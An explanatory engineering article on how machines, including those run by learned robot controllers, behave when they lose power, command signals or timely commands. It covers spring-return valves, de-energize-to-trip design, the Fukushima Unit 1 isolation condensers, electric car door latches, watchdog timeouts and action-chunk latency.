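# Default failure states of AI-controlled machines, and why redundant channels fail together

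## Actuators, controllers and what it means to fail safely

A default failure state is the position or behaviour that a machine takes when it loses its power, its command signal or its controller. If the electricity fails, a spring clamps a lift's brake and the cabin stops, while an electric car window stays where it is. Every computer-controlled valve, motor, brake and steering rack has such a default, whether an engineer chose it or the part just happens to behave that way. Where the default alone is not good enough, engineers add backup equipment, which helps only if it survives whatever disabled the original. Both problems are old, but using a trained model as the controller adds a newer one, because the model can keep issuing well-formed commands that are wrong.

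### The control chain

For example, a robot arm might pick metal castings out of a bin and set them on a conveyor while people work nearby. A position sensor in each joint and a camera measure where the arm and the castings are. Their readings go to a computer running a trained model, which converts them many times a second into a command that sets the speed of each joint, such as the shoulder or elbow, in degrees per second. The command travels along a cable to a motor drive, the electronics that feed current to the motor that turns the joint. All of this equipment runs on the building's mains power.

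The motor here is the *actuator*, the device that turns a command into physical action. The computer with its model is a *learned controller*, whose mapping from sensor readings to commands came from training on data rather than being written by hand. Industrial protection equipment has the same structure. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), teaching material from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, divides it into input elements, a logic solver and final elements, powered by electric, pneumatic or hydraulic supplies.

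A machine can lose energy across the whole chain or in only one part of it, and partial loss is often harder to handle. If the mains fails, the motors stop driving the arm and it falls. If only the camera's supply fails, the motors still have full power and the model receives a black image. *Fail-Safe Design of Process Control Loops* (2003), guidance from Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL), describes how to analyze such losses. Designers list the energy source of every component and trace how losing that source affects the component and then the loop's final output.

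A lost signal can do more harm than a lost supply, because the controller may respond to the loss as if it were a real reading. LANL gives the example of a heated process in which a higher temperature produces a higher air pressure in the signal line. If the line leaks, the pressure drops and the controller adds heat, as it would to a cold process. The high-temperature alarm never sounds. An extra alarm for low signals catches only an abrupt loss. With a slow leak, the controller raises the temperature gradually and nothing indicates a fault. One remedy is to reverse the signal, so that a high temperature gives a low pressure and a dead line looks like overheating. For the slow leak, LANL recommends a second alarm circuit connected directly to the sensor. The arm has a similar problem if its camera freezes on the last frame, because the camera keeps sending a valid image of the bin even after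 the bin has changed.

Computation fails when the program crashes, hangs or runs late. To deal with such failures, a watchdog timer triggers the default state if the controller does not signal in time. But LANL cautions that some digital controllers fail in unpredictable ways. It also warns that restarting after an outage can be dangerous, because most controllers offer several restart settings and some combinations can cause unexpected and unsafe operation. For example, a robot arm that resumes an interrupted movement when power returns could hit someone who has leaned in to inspect it.

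The last way the chain can fail is by producing a wrong command, such as one that sends the gripper towards a gloved hand instead of a casting. Voltmeters and timers can't detect this failure because every part has power, every message arrives, and the program runs on time.

### Safe states, safety functions and channels

Whether any of these losses matters depends on what the machine should do instead. A *safe state* is a condition of the whole machine and its surroundings in which a given hazard is under control. A *safety function* is the specific action that brings the machine to that state, or keeps it there, when the hazard arises. One hazard for the arm is striking a person who reaches into its working area. The safety function might be to cut motor power and clamp the joint brakes whenever somebody breaks a curtain of light beams across the opening. In the safe state, the arm is at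 rest, its load is held, and nobody is underneath or trapped.

Every machine has a default failure state, whether or not anybody planned it. An arm without brakes, for example, sags when it fails. Much of fail-safe engineering consists of making sure the default state is a safe one.

A *channel* is a complete path, from sensor through logic to actuator, that can perform a function alone. The light curtain, a safety relay and the switch that cuts the motor supply form one channel. A second light curtain wired to the same relay does not make a second channel, because both curtains depend on that relay. Lundteigen therefore requires independent protection systems to have their own input elements, logic and final elements, though she notes that plants with many valves sometimes let two shutdown systems share a valve, each operating it through its own solenoid valve. The procedure in Lundteigen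 (2026), in *Functional Safety*, gives a channel the rating of its lowest-rated device. Two complete channels can still fail together if they share a power supply. The failure of two or more channels from one shared cause is called a common cause failure.

Whether an actuator state such as "valve closed" or "motor off" is safe depends on the machine and what it is doing, but component standards encourage treating the actuator's state as the safe state. Schneider Electric's *Functional Safety Terminology* reproduces two definitions. The process industry standard defines the safe state as a state of the process, while the motor drive standard defines it as a state of the drive. A drive manufacturer has little choice but to use the second definition, since it does not know what load the motor will carry. The same glossary defines *safe torque off*, a function that prevents force-producing power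 from reaching the motor. On a level conveyor, that is probably enough. On an arm holding a ten-kilogram casting, torque off without a brake drops the casting. A brake holds the casting up, but if the arm has already pinned somebody against the bin, the brake keeps them pinned.

Lundteigen resolves the ambiguity by distinguishing two senses of "safe state". The equipment is in a safe state when the risk of harm is sufficiently low, and a device's safe state is whatever helps the equipment get there or stay there, so the analysis has to start from the equipment. In a car with two steering motors, for example, switching off a faulty motor is safe only if the other can steer the car adequately on its own at that speed.

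The differences between machines are even larger. In Lundteigen's examples, an oil and gas facility shuts down, some chemical plants have to keep running until a reaction is complete, and an aircraft flies on to the nearest airport. Sometimes one machine needs opposite states at different moments. An airbag's safe state is "released", yet releasing it on an open road can make the driver lose control. Where no single state is safe in every scenario, Lundteigen advises choosing the one that suits the most critical operating mode. This is sensible, but it means accepting some risk in the other modes, and the designer should know what that risk is.

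### Safe and dangerous failures

Engineers call a failure of safety equipment a *safe failure* if the equipment acts when it isn't needed, and a *dangerous failure* if it doesn't act when it is. A faulty light curtain that stops a robot arm with nobody near it has failed safely. If a relay's contacts have welded together and the arm keeps moving when somebody reaches in, the failure is dangerous.

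A needless stop is obvious at once, but a welded relay may go unnoticed until it is needed. Automatic self-tests find some dangerous faults early. According to Lundteigen, the share they find is often 80 to 99 per cent for the controllers of protection systems, 70 to 90 per cent for their sensors, and zero for shutdown valves. Faults are thus hardest to detect in advance in the part that does the physical work, which is one reason designers care so much about the position a valve takes when it fails.

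Fail-safe devices are safe only in a narrow sense. Lundteigen points out that they may cause more unplanned stops, and she treats this as a drawback of putting safety before production. The stops can also reduce safety indirectly, because an operator whose robot arm halts ten times a shift has a motive to bypass the light curtain.

Whether a component's failure is safe or dangerous depends on the system it is part of. A valve that sticks shut has failed safely on a fuel line but dangerously on a cooling line. IADC Lexicon's *Dangerous Failure*, an entry in a drilling-industry glossary, gives an international definition that ties the concept to a given safety action and under which it is irrelevant for an individual item on the shelf. According to the companion entry, *Random Failure*, components have only failure modes, which become safe or dangerous once somebody builds the component into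 a safety system.

Standards differ on which failures count as safe, even when failures are judged by their effect on the safety function. *Safe vs Dangerous*, a commentary by an engineer at the chip manufacturer Analog Devices, traces the difference to a revision of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. Since 2010, IEC 61508 has classed a failure as safe only if it triggers the safety function or makes triggering more likely. Failures with no direct effect on the safety function have their own category. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, has no such category, so car engineers typically count those failures as safe.

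The commentary gives the example of a toxic gas meter with a stated accuracy of plus or minus two per cent, used where a concentration above ten per cent can kill. If a stuck bit makes the meter read one per cent low, the failure is dangerous because the alarm is less likely to sound when it should. One can also argue that the failure has no effect, because the reading is still within the stated accuracy. A manufacturer's figure for the proportion of "safe failures" in a part therefore means little unless one knows which standard and use the manufacturer assumed.

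### Fail-safe and its relatives

Engineers use several terms for what happens after a fault, but they use them inconsistently. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) proposes fixed definitions for cars. Research papers in that field use such terms without defining them, and the safety standards mostly do the same.

*Fail-safe* equipment, such as a lift brake, goes to its safe state when a fault occurs. The term covers only particular faults. Lundteigen ties it to conditions such as loss of power or of a sensor signal, and a lift brake with worn linings is not safe just because its spring still works. Equipment is *fail-passive* if it stops acting and leaves the machine undisturbed, as cruise control does when it drops out and the driver still has the pedals. This is harmless only if somebody is ready to take over.

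*Fail-operational* equipment keeps providing the needed function after a fault, perhaps at reduced performance. For example, a twin-engine airliner can keep flying on one engine. Some engineers use the term only for equipment that maintains full performance, and call it *fail-degraded* if performance drops.

With *fail-in-place* equipment, the actuator stays where it was, like the car window. This can be the gentlest outcome available, but the position may no longer suit the conditions. LANL's fail-safe guidance doesn't cover valves that hold their last position. *Fail-secure* equipment keeps people or things out when it fails. An electronic lock on a storeroom stays locked in a power cut, while the lock on a fire exit has to release.

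The terms for failure states overlap because some describe a movement and others describe a result. An arm whose brakes clamp when it loses power fails in place, but whether it also fails safe depends on the load and where people are standing.

### What a learned controller changes

A learned controller can crash, lose power or stop receiving data like any other computer, and the usual defaults then apply. A wrong command from a controller that is working normally is harder to deal with. Hand-written programs also produce such commands, and engineers worried about them long before learned controllers existed. As Lundteigen recounts, protection systems ran on simple relays until programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s. Many specialists doubted that software belonged in these systems, because they found it less transparent than wiring and its faults could stay hidden until a particular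 operating condition triggered them. The industry responded with IEC 61508, first published in 1998, much of which concerns how people specify, write and test such systems.

Those doubts are stronger with a learned controller, because it has no written mapping from readings to commands that a reviewer could check line by line. A draft of the standard's third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), is only now introducing definitions for artificial intelligence as a class of software technology.

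The errors of a learned controller often arrive as well-formed commands, in the right format, within the permitted speed range and on schedule. Defaults that respond to loss act only when a voltage, pulse or message is missing. When the arm's model steers the gripper towards a hand, nothing is missing, so the brakes stay open. Catching the error takes a separate source of knowledge about what the arm should not be doing, such as the light curtain. Lundteigen remarks, about level gauges, that a perfectly reliable device will not be safe if it is unfit for its purpose, and the same holds for a computer that reliably runs an unsuitable model.

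A learned controller may also lengthen the chain of components the arm depends on. If the model needs more computing power than fits in the arm's cabinet, the camera images go to a server elsewhere and the commands come back over a network. The arm then depends on the network, the server and the server's power supply, and the factory may control none of them. Delay also becomes a fault, because the scene can change in the half second between the camera taking an image and the arm receiving the command computed from it.

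How much of this affects the safety function depends on the machine's design. In a process plant, the protection system is normally separate from the control system, so an operator could replace the controller with a trained model without changing the protection system. Lundteigen observes that this separation is not always possible. In machinery and railway signalling, safety functions are often part of normal operation. When they are, replacing the controller with a trained model also replaces the safety function.

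## What an actuator does when its power is lost

When an actuator loses power, it can move only with energy already stored in it or acting on it, such as energy from a compressed spring, a raised weight or fluid pressure in a pipe. Designers therefore set the default failure state mostly by choosing where that energy comes from and which way it moves the actuator.

In a pneumatic control valve, compressed air presses on a diaphragm, which moves a stem and lifts a plug off its seat. A large spring pushes the other way. If the air pressure falls, the spring drives the plug to one end of its travel. *Valve Failure Modes*, a page of an online instrumentation textbook, explains how designers choose which end. Here air lifts the stem to open the valve, so the valve is "air-to-open" and closes when the air fails. If the actuator instead uses air to push the stem down, the same valve body becomes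 "air-to-close", and the spring opens it when the air fails.

In the brake on a robot joint, springs press the friction discs together and an electromagnet pulls them apart for as long as current flows, so a power cut clamps the joint. Gravity can also move an actuator to a safe position. In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, and the rods fall in when the current stops. But gravity helps only where down is the safe direction, which it isn't for an arm holding a casting over a person's foot.

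A plain electric actuator has no spring. Its motor turns a screw or a gearbox, and when the power is lost, friction usually holds the actuator in position. Pneumatic pistons that use air to move in both directions also tend to stay in place, although the flow through the valve can slowly push an unbalanced plug open or shut. To lock the valve, designers add a device that traps the air in the cylinder. They can also give an electric actuator a return spring, but it then needs a stronger motor to compress the spring.

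### De-energize-to-trip and energize-to-trip

Engineers call an automatic safety shutdown a *trip*. In a *de-energize-to-trip* design, removing power causes the trip. *Energize-to-Trip vs De-energize-to-Trip in Functional Safety*, from the training firm Risknowlogy, describes a typical shutdown valve. In normal operation, current through a coil keeps a small solenoid valve in position so that air can reach the main valve and hold it open against its spring. When the safety logic detects a hazard, it switches off the current. The solenoid valve then vents the air, and the spring closes the main valve. A cut cable, a dead power supply or a failed compressor also causes the main valve to close. The valve won't close if its stem has corroded in place, because the spring can't move it.

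In an *energize-to-trip* design, the safety action needs power. Risknowlogy gives the example of a closed relief valve that a motor must open when the pressure gets too high. If the power is out then, the valve stays shut and the pressure keeps rising. The fault is also easy to miss, because the motor sits idle for months whether or not its supply works. In a de-energize-to-trip circuit, a dead supply stops the plant at once.

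Energize-to-trip makes sense when the action needs power anyway, as when a pump has to inject a chemical to stop a runaway reaction. It also makes sense when a needless trip would do serious harm, a case the consultancy Kenexis (2023) mentions. For example, a fire system that floods a machine hall with carbon dioxide shouldn't release the gas every time the power dips, because the gas can suffocate anyone inside.

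According to Kenexis, IEC 61511, the process industry's safety standard, allows such designs if the plant has an alarm for loss of supply and a way to detect a break in the circuit, such as sending a small current through the line and checking that it comes back. Since its 2016 edition, the standard has recommended a backup supply rather than strictly requiring one. The alarm only alerts maintenance staff to the loss of protection, so operators also need substitute protection until the repair is done.

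Suppose, for illustration, that the relief valve, its motor and its logic fail on 0.5 per cent of demands, and that the power supply is out 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If the equipment failures and the outages are independent, the function fails on 1 − (0.995 × 0.99), or about 1.5 per cent of demands, three times the figure for the valve equipment alone. If an alarm and quick repairs cut the outages to 9 hours a year, the figure falls to about 0.6 per cent. These estimates may be too low, because whatever cut the power may also have caused the high pressure. With a de-energize-to-trip valve, the same outages would add no dangerous failures, but each one would stop the plant.

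Risknowlogy argues that either de-energize-to-trip or energize-to-trip is acceptable if engineers can demonstrate the required risk reduction. That is fair, but for energize-to-trip they must show that more things will keep working, and that people will respond to the alarm.

### Working backwards from the valve

A spring in the valve protects against loss of air. To protect against a broken wire or a failed sensor, the rest of the loop has to push the valve in the same direction as the spring. *Valve Failure Modes* recommends choosing the safest valve position first and then setting each instrument so that its most likely faults move the valve to that position.

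In the textbook's example, a controller regulates a large engine's temperature by adjusting the flow of cooling water. A closed valve would overheat the engine, while a wide-open valve would only make it run cool and less efficiently. The valve should therefore fail open, so it should be an air-to-close valve.

A converter next to the valve turns an electrical signal of 4 to 20 milliamps into an air pressure of 3 to 15 pounds per square inch. A broken or short-circuited wire leaves the converter with no current. Low pressure opens the valve, so the converter should give its lowest pressure at its lowest current. The controller should likewise lower its output when its input falls, so that a loose wire on the input side also opens the valve.

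That leaves the temperature transmitter, which turns the sensor's reading into a current. The valve has to open further as the engine gets hotter, and everything after the transmitter opens the valve when the signal falls, so the transmitter has to send less current as the temperature rises. If it has a setting for its output when the sensor burns out, that should also be the low end of the range.

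The result looks odd to anyone who expects a stronger signal to mean more water. *Valve Failure Modes* therefore calls for clear documentation and an operator display with the scale reversed, so that a wide-open valve still reads 100 per cent and operators don't lose time converting the reading in an emergency.

This scheme does not work with some sensors. LANL's example is a thermistor, whose resistance falls as it warms. A short circuit looks like extreme heat and a broken wire looks like extreme cold, so no transmitter setting makes both faults push the valve the safe way. But a thermocouple generates its own voltage, and either fault removes the signal.

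A fuel valve on a furnace needs the opposite default from the cooling valve. If it fails open, the furnace may overheat, or unburnt gas may collect after the flame goes out, so the spring should close it. Only the valve has to change. Heat is the danger in both loops, so the converter, controller and transmitter can keep the settings they had for cooling water. LANL makes the same distinction for a heat exchanger, where a steam valve should fail closed and a refrigerant valve should fail open.

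### The cost of needless trips

A de-energize-to-trip design shuts the machine down whenever it loses power, including the many times when the loss is unrelated to a hazard. Engineers call these needless shutdowns *spurious trips*. To illustrate, suppose that six parts must all work to keep a valve open and that each fails once in twenty years. The valve then closes needlessly 0.3 times a year, and a plant with fifty such valves has fifteen needless closures a year.

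Each closure interrupts production, and restarting has its own risks. As with the light curtain, frequent stops tempt operators to bypass the protection, in this case with a jumper wire that keeps the solenoid valve energized regardless of the safety logic.

Removing the cause of the trips is better. LANL describes a loop with two transmitters in which a selector passes on the lower reading and an alarm sounds if either transmitter's reading differs too much from the selected one. The loop should shut down only if both alarms sound, so maintenance staff can replace one faulty transmitter while the process keeps running.

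### The isolation condensers at Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011, a loss of power triggered a dangerous default at Unit 1 of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The unit had two isolation condensers, A and B, which could cool the reactor without a pump. Steam from the reactor rose into pipes inside a tank of cold water, condensed and flowed back down. Each condenser had four motor-driven valves that could cut it off from the reactor if one of its pipes broke.

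The Japanese government's investigation committee describes the break detector in *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS* (TEPCO ran the plant). Sensors compared the pressures on the outer and inner sides of a pipe bend, which differ more when steam rushes towards a break. If the difference grew too large, the detection circuit opened and its current stopped. This released a relay, which switched on the motors that closed the valves. A dead battery also stopped the current and so released the relay.

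Losing power therefore made the detector signal the valves to close (de-energize-to-trip), but the valves needed about 20 to 30 seconds of power to close (energize-to-trip).

Seawater from the tsunami flooded electrical equipment at Fukushima Daiichi at about 15:37. The power supplies may not all have failed at the same moment, and the order in which they failed determined which valves closed. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority reconstructed the sequence in its *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014).

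| Valves | Motor supply | Just before the power failed | Regulator's estimate for afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2A, 2B (outside the containment) | DC | Open | Closed by the signal |
| 3A, 3B (outside the containment) | DC | Closed by operators | Closed |
| 1B, 4B (inside the containment) | AC | Open | Probably still open, because their AC supply failed first |
| 1A, 4A (inside the containment) | AC | Open | Unknown |

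A separate investigation by the Japanese parliament did not accept that the fail-safe function had worked as designed. It argued that AC power recharges the batteries, so DC power could not have failed while AC power was still available to close the inner valves. The Nuclear Regulation Authority replied that water in a DC panel would cut off DC power even if the chargers were working. It concluded that the sequence was possible but that nobody could confirm it, because nobody knows exactly when each panel failed. In a summary, the Science Council of Japan judged that the valves closed almost completely (SCJ, 2017).

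Operators had shut down condenser B at 15:03 and had been opening and closing valve 3A to control the reactor pressure. Valve 3A was probably shut when the power failed, so both condensers were already off when the signal closed more valves. Those closures made the condensers harder to restart. Nobody could move the inner valves from the control room without AC power.

The crew didn't realize any of this at first. The indicator lamps were dark, nobody on the shift had operated the condensers before that day, and nobody thought of the fail-safe function. At 18:18 some lamps came back on and showed that two of condenser A's valves were closed. The crew guessed why and opened them, but they saw little steam, feared that the tank was running low, and shut the condenser off again seven minutes later. The site's emergency centre still believed the condenser was running and worried more about Unit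 2. When TEPCO checked the tanks in October, condenser A's was still about 65 per cent full and condenser B's about 85 per cent. The normal level is 80 per cent.

Closing the valves was a reasonable default for a broken pipe, the accident the designers had assumed, because it would keep radioactive steam from escaping. After the tsunami, the reactor had lost almost all its other cooling and needed the condensers, so the default made the accident worse. *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter* calls the system "fail-dangerous" in that situation. Leaving the valves open on a loss of power would also have been risky, because a pipe that broke during a blackout would have kept leaking steam. But the designers could at least have given a dead battery and a broken pipe different signals, and the operators could have learned in training which way the valves would move.

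### Electric door latches

The safe default for a car door with an electric latch also depends on the accident. Pressing a button sends current to a small actuator that releases the door, so without power the latch stays engaged. This is the right default on the road because it keeps people from falling out, but it can trap them in a burning car if a crash has cut the power.

The remedy is a mechanical release that works without electricity, but people have to be able to find it. Kovac (2026) explains in *Tesla's electronic doors are forcing a rethink of car safety rules* that the front doors of a Tesla have a lever beside the window controls that passengers may not know about. According to wallstreet-online's *Teslas Türgriff-Problem*, the Model Y manual states that some cars have no mechanical release in the back. Kovac reports that Bloomberg counted at least 15 people killed in crashes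 where a Tesla's doors failed to open. The count doesn't show how many would have lived if the doors had worked. Defects in electronic door handles have also led to recalls of Ford and Fisker vehicles, according to NPR's *China bans hidden car door handles, a design popularized by Tesla* (2026).

China has gone furthest in regulating these latches. *China tightens vehicle safety rules with new door handle standard* (Li, 2026) describes a mandatory standard that, from 1 January 2027, requires every door except the tailgate to have a mechanical release both inside and outside. *China will ban hidden door handles on cars starting in 2027* (Associated Press, 2026) adds that manufacturers have until 1 January 2029 to change models that already have approval. In August 2026, Sinkewicz (2026) reported that Tesla was recalling nearly 3 million vehicles because their doors may be difficult to open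 after a crash. According to wallstreet-online, the recall is in China, and Tesla conceded that the emergency release was hard to recognize and use.

The United States has no such rule yet. Its standard for door latches aims to keep people from being thrown out in a crash. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, acknowledges that it has no requirements for where an emergency release should be or how manufacturers should label it. In July 2026 NHTSA refused to open a defect investigation into the releases on the 2022 Model 3, but it granted a separate petition to consider a new standard. Kovac stresses that this only starts a process that could take years. In May 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would force NHTSA to require accessible mechanical releases inside cars with electronic latches, but neither chamber had passed it by late July.

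### Keeping the energy cut-off out of the controller's reach

A learned controller should not be able to keep an actuator energized once a safety function has signaled to cut its energy. In the robot cell, this means putting the light curtain's relay contacts directly in the circuits that supply the motors and the brake coils. The computer running the model can command any speed while the relay is closed. When somebody breaks the light beams, the relay opens, the motors lose power and the brakes clamp, whatever the model is commanding. On a control valve, a solenoid valve between the converter and the actuator does the same job. Once the safety logic has vented the air, the spring closes the valve even if the model is commanding "fully open".

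This protection is easy to lose by accident. If the light curtain only sends a message to the model's computer and relies on it to cut the power, a software fault can keep the arm moving. The same is true if the computer can reset the relay, switch on a bypass or change the curtain's settings over the network. Resetting should require a deliberate action by a person. Fukushima's closing signal, for example, stayed on until the crew pressed a reset button in the control room.

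People sometimes need to override the default. The crew of Unit 1 had good reason to reopen the condenser valves, and a passenger in a burning car has to be able to open the door. A manual override should therefore work without the controller, and ideally without power, as a lever connected to the latch by a cable does.

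## What happens when the command signal is lost

A robot arm whose network cable has come loose still has its motors, brakes and mains power, but it receives no commands. Springs and gravity can't move it to its default state, because the power that holds them back is still on. Some device close to the actuator has to detect that valid commands have stopped and switch to another behaviour.

### Detecting the loss

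A 4 to 20 milliamp signal positions the engine's cooling valve. If the scale started at zero milliamps, a cut wire would look the same as a command for 0 per cent. Instead, 0 per cent is 4 milliamps, so a working sender always supplies some current, and the receiver can treat anything well below 4 milliamps as a fault. This check misses a partial short circuit, which, as LANL notes, lowers the signal without removing it. A command of 12 milliamps (50 per cent) might arrive as 9 milliamps (about 31 per cent), which is also a valid command.

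On a digital link, the sender transmits a short message, called a *heartbeat*, at fixed intervals. Each heartbeat restarts the receiver's watchdog timer. But a heartbeat shows only that the program sending it is running. If one program on the arm's computer sends the heartbeat and another runs the model, the model can hang while the heartbeats continue. The program that runs the model should therefore send the heartbeat, and only after it has read the sensors and computed a new command.

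Messages can also arrive twice, out of order or damaged. The receiver can use sequence numbers to detect repeated and missing messages, and a checksum to detect damaged ones. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a Siemens robot cell that uses PROFIsafe, a protocol that combines both checks with a watchdog. Because the checks take place at the two ends of the connection, safety messages can cross an ordinary wireless network.

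None of this catches data that was already old when the sender transmitted it. A frozen camera's last image can keep arriving in freshly numbered messages with correct checksums. A timestamp reveals the image's age if the camera adds it when it captures the image. If the forwarding program adds the timestamp instead, every copy looks new. The receiver's clock also has to agree with the camera's. For replies from a remote server, a robot can avoid relying on two clocks by putting its own time in the request and having the server copy it into the reply.

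### Choosing a response

When the command signal is lost, the receiver can hold the last command, go to a preset value, ramp the machine down, or hand control to a local controller.

Holding the last command works for short gaps in slow processes. If a cooling valve misses two seconds of commands, its last position is probably still about right. But if a car loses its steering command halfway round a bend, the last steering angle will soon be wrong.

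The effect of holding the last command also depends on what that command specifies. A robot that holds a commanded position stands still. The arm in the casting cell receives speeds, so its joints keep turning until something stops them. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) consider pausing a reasonable default for their position-controlled arms. Their simulated tasks use force commands, and no force command simply means "stay where you are".

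A preset value doesn't depend on the last command, but it has to suit each signal. According to Rockwell Automation's *De-Energize to Trip systems*, the company's safety controller sets all its outputs to zero when it detects a fault. It also sets the inputs from a faulty input module to zero. Some safety devices have two contacts that should always give opposite readings, so when both read zero, the controller latches a fault that somebody has to clear. Rockwell Automation therefore advises programmers to substitute a one for the normally closed contact's reading whenever the connection fails. Omitting this step causes a second, unnecessary fault, but it isn't unsafe.

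Ramping down is useful when a sudden stop would tip a load or throw a passenger forward. It takes time and usually power, and the machine remains hazardous until the ramp ends. The machine may also stop in a bad place, as when a robotaxi stops in a junction and waits for remote staff.

A local controller can keep the machine working, but it needs its own program and access to sensors. *Edge Computing and its Application in Robotics* (2025), a survey, describes robots that lose contact with their remote computer and keep waiting for it, even though the link may never come back. The survey recommends that the robot take over the task itself. This is difficult if designers have split one algorithm between the robot and the server, because the robot then has only part of it. Switching controllers can also cause a jolt. If the remote controller was running a pump at 80 per cent and the local one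 calls for 40, the local one should start at 80 and move down gradually.

### The time available

Any of these responses works only if it is fast enough:

detection time + switching time + time to reach the safe state < time until harm

The three times on the left follow one another, and the time until harm starts at the fault, not at its detection. Engineers in the process industry call the time until harm the *process safety time*, and car engineers call it the *fault-tolerant time interval*.

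Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) when its driving computer stops sending commands, and a separate brake controller can slow it by 6 metres per second every second. The braking distance is 15² ÷ (2 × 6), or 18.75 metres. If the watchdog expires after 0.2 seconds and switching to the brake controller takes another 0.05 seconds, the car first travels 3.75 metres at full speed, so it stops in 22.5 metres. If the watchdog takes 1 second and switching takes 0.1 seconds, the car travels 16.5 metres before it brakes and stops in about 35 metres.

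If a stationary lorry is 30 metres ahead, the car with the faster watchdog stops 7.5 metres short of it, while the other car hits it at about 8 metres per second (29 km/h). At 15 metres per second, with a braking distance of 18.75 metres, the longest delay that avoids a collision is (30 − 18.75) ÷ 15 = 0.75 seconds.

For a braking car, comparing distances is better than comparing times. Without braking, the car would reach the lorry in 2 seconds. The faster system prevents the crash even though it needs 2.75 seconds to stop the car, because braking slows its approach. If we compared only the times, the system would seem to fail the condition.

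A very short timeout causes needless stops, because some messages arrive late even on a healthy network. The timeout has to be longer than normal delays but short enough to prevent harm. If no timeout meets both requirements, the car has to drive more slowly. At 10 metres per second, the permissible delay in front of the lorry rises to about 2.2 seconds. Slower processes allow far longer timeouts. *HearthNet* (2026), which describes AI agents that manage a smart home, waits 60 seconds by default before treating a silent agent as unresponsive, long enough for a car at 15 metres per second to travel 900 metres.

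A machine may take much longer to stop than its electronics take to receive the command. *CoEvolve* (2026) reports a stopping test with two humanoid robots moving a shared load. The robots' software received the stop command within about 15 milliseconds of the trigger, but both robots moved about 0.48 metres after the trigger. The whole planned movement was only 0.25 metres. This result comes from a single recording, which did not identify the cause. Still, it is a good reason to measure the stop at the robot rather than at the network connection.

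### Learned controllers that respond late

Large learned controllers often take longer to compute a command than the interval between commands. A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, converts camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), one run takes 50 to 300 milliseconds, while the joint motors need a new target at least every 20 milliseconds. Black and colleagues measured 76 milliseconds for a VLA called π0.5, plus 10 to 20 milliseconds for the local network between robot and server.

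The model produces a batch of future movements, called an *action chunk*, and the robot carries out part of it while the server computes the next one. In Black and colleagues' tests, a chunk contained 50 movements of 20 milliseconds each, one second in total. New camera images have no effect on the arm until the next chunk arrives. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* points out that if something disturbs the arm in the meantime, only the joint motors respond, by holding to the planned positions whether or not that is appropriate.

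*Leave No Observation Behind* (2025) gives a condition for avoiding gaps. Let H be the number of movements in a chunk, d the delay measured in movements, and e the number of movements that the robot carries out before switching to a new chunk. The condition is

d ≤ e ≤ H − d

If e is less than d, the robot finishes its movements before the next chunk is ready. If e is greater than H − d, the current chunk runs out while the server is still computing. Both limits can hold only if d is at most half of H, so a one-second chunk can cover a delay of at most half a second.

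Simulations in *DynamicVLA* (2026) fit this limit. With 20 movements per chunk and a normal delay of about 6 movements, the robot tolerated roughly 4 more, for a total of about 10. Beyond that, it had to wait between chunks and succeeded less often.

When the robot has no movements left to carry out, it commonly holds its position. The controller in *Scaling VLA Serving Under Robotic Execution Constraints* (2026) pauses until it has usable new movements. *VLA Handover* (2026) measured the effect of such waiting in a simulator, where increasing the server delay from 0.1 to 1 second added 3.6 to 5.0 seconds to the average task but reduced the success rate by only 1.3 to 5.5 percentage points.

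Those tasks used stationary objects, which stay in place during a pause. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulated tasks with objects moving at 0.1 metres per second. A delay of 100 milliseconds cut the success rate from 71.5 to 40.5 per cent in one task and from 86.5 to 74.0 per cent in another. Pauses hurt tasks that need continuous motion, and outdated images hurt tasks that need precision.

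The images are older than the delay alone would make them, because they keep ageing while the robot carries out the chunk. When the robot pauses for each new chunk, Wen and colleagues give the average age as (e − 1)/2 + d movements, where e is the number of movements carried out per chunk and d is the delay measured in movements. With five movements of 50 milliseconds per chunk and a delay of 100 milliseconds, the average age is four movements, or 200 milliseconds. The object moves 2 centimetres in that time, which may be enough for the gripper to miss a drawer handle.

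A late chunk can also conflict with the one in progress. If the old plan passes above an obstacle and the new plan passes below it, switching between them jerks the arm. Averaging the two makes the motion smoother but may send the arm towards the obstacle. Black and colleagues tested two averaging methods on real arms with 100 and 200 milliseconds of extra delay. Both made the arms oscillate so strongly that the protective stop triggered. In their own method, the model keeps the movements the robot will carry out during the delay and regenerates only the later ones. It worked equally well at all the delays they tested.

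Methods for hiding a delay do not solve the problem of a dead link, and may make it worse. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that longer buffers tolerate delays but can prolong outdated behaviour. In *When to Switch* (2026), Yu, Kim and colleagues reduced a real robot's idle time about fivefold by making its chunks of actions four times as long. But they found that errors cluster where the robot switches between parts of a task, such as from approaching an object to gripping it, and that these errors grow with chunk length. Their training method reduces the errors, but the robot still carries out each longer chunk without new images.

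If the link fails as a one-second chunk of movements begins, a gripper moving at half a metre per second can travel half a metre before the chunk ends. Designers should count the time left in the chunk as part of the detection time, unless a separate watchdog can cancel the remaining movements. *Physical AI* includes cancellation among the functions robot software needs, along with timestamps, queue-length limits and rules for handling expired results.

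### Cloud models and local fallbacks

A remote model can respond late even when the network is working well, because other robots are using the same server. *Serving Agentic Robot Fleets* (2026) measures a server's capacity as the number of robots it can supply with no more than 1 per cent of control steps lacking a movement to carry out. Each robot has to request its next chunk of movements before the current one runs out, because otherwise it will have to wait.

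For mobile robots, link quality also depends on location. *Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity* (2026) treats the place where the robot sends its request as a temporary destination in the route planner. The planner also considers where the robot will be when the answer arrives. This can avoid some signal losses, but the robot still needs a default for the ones it doesn't predict.

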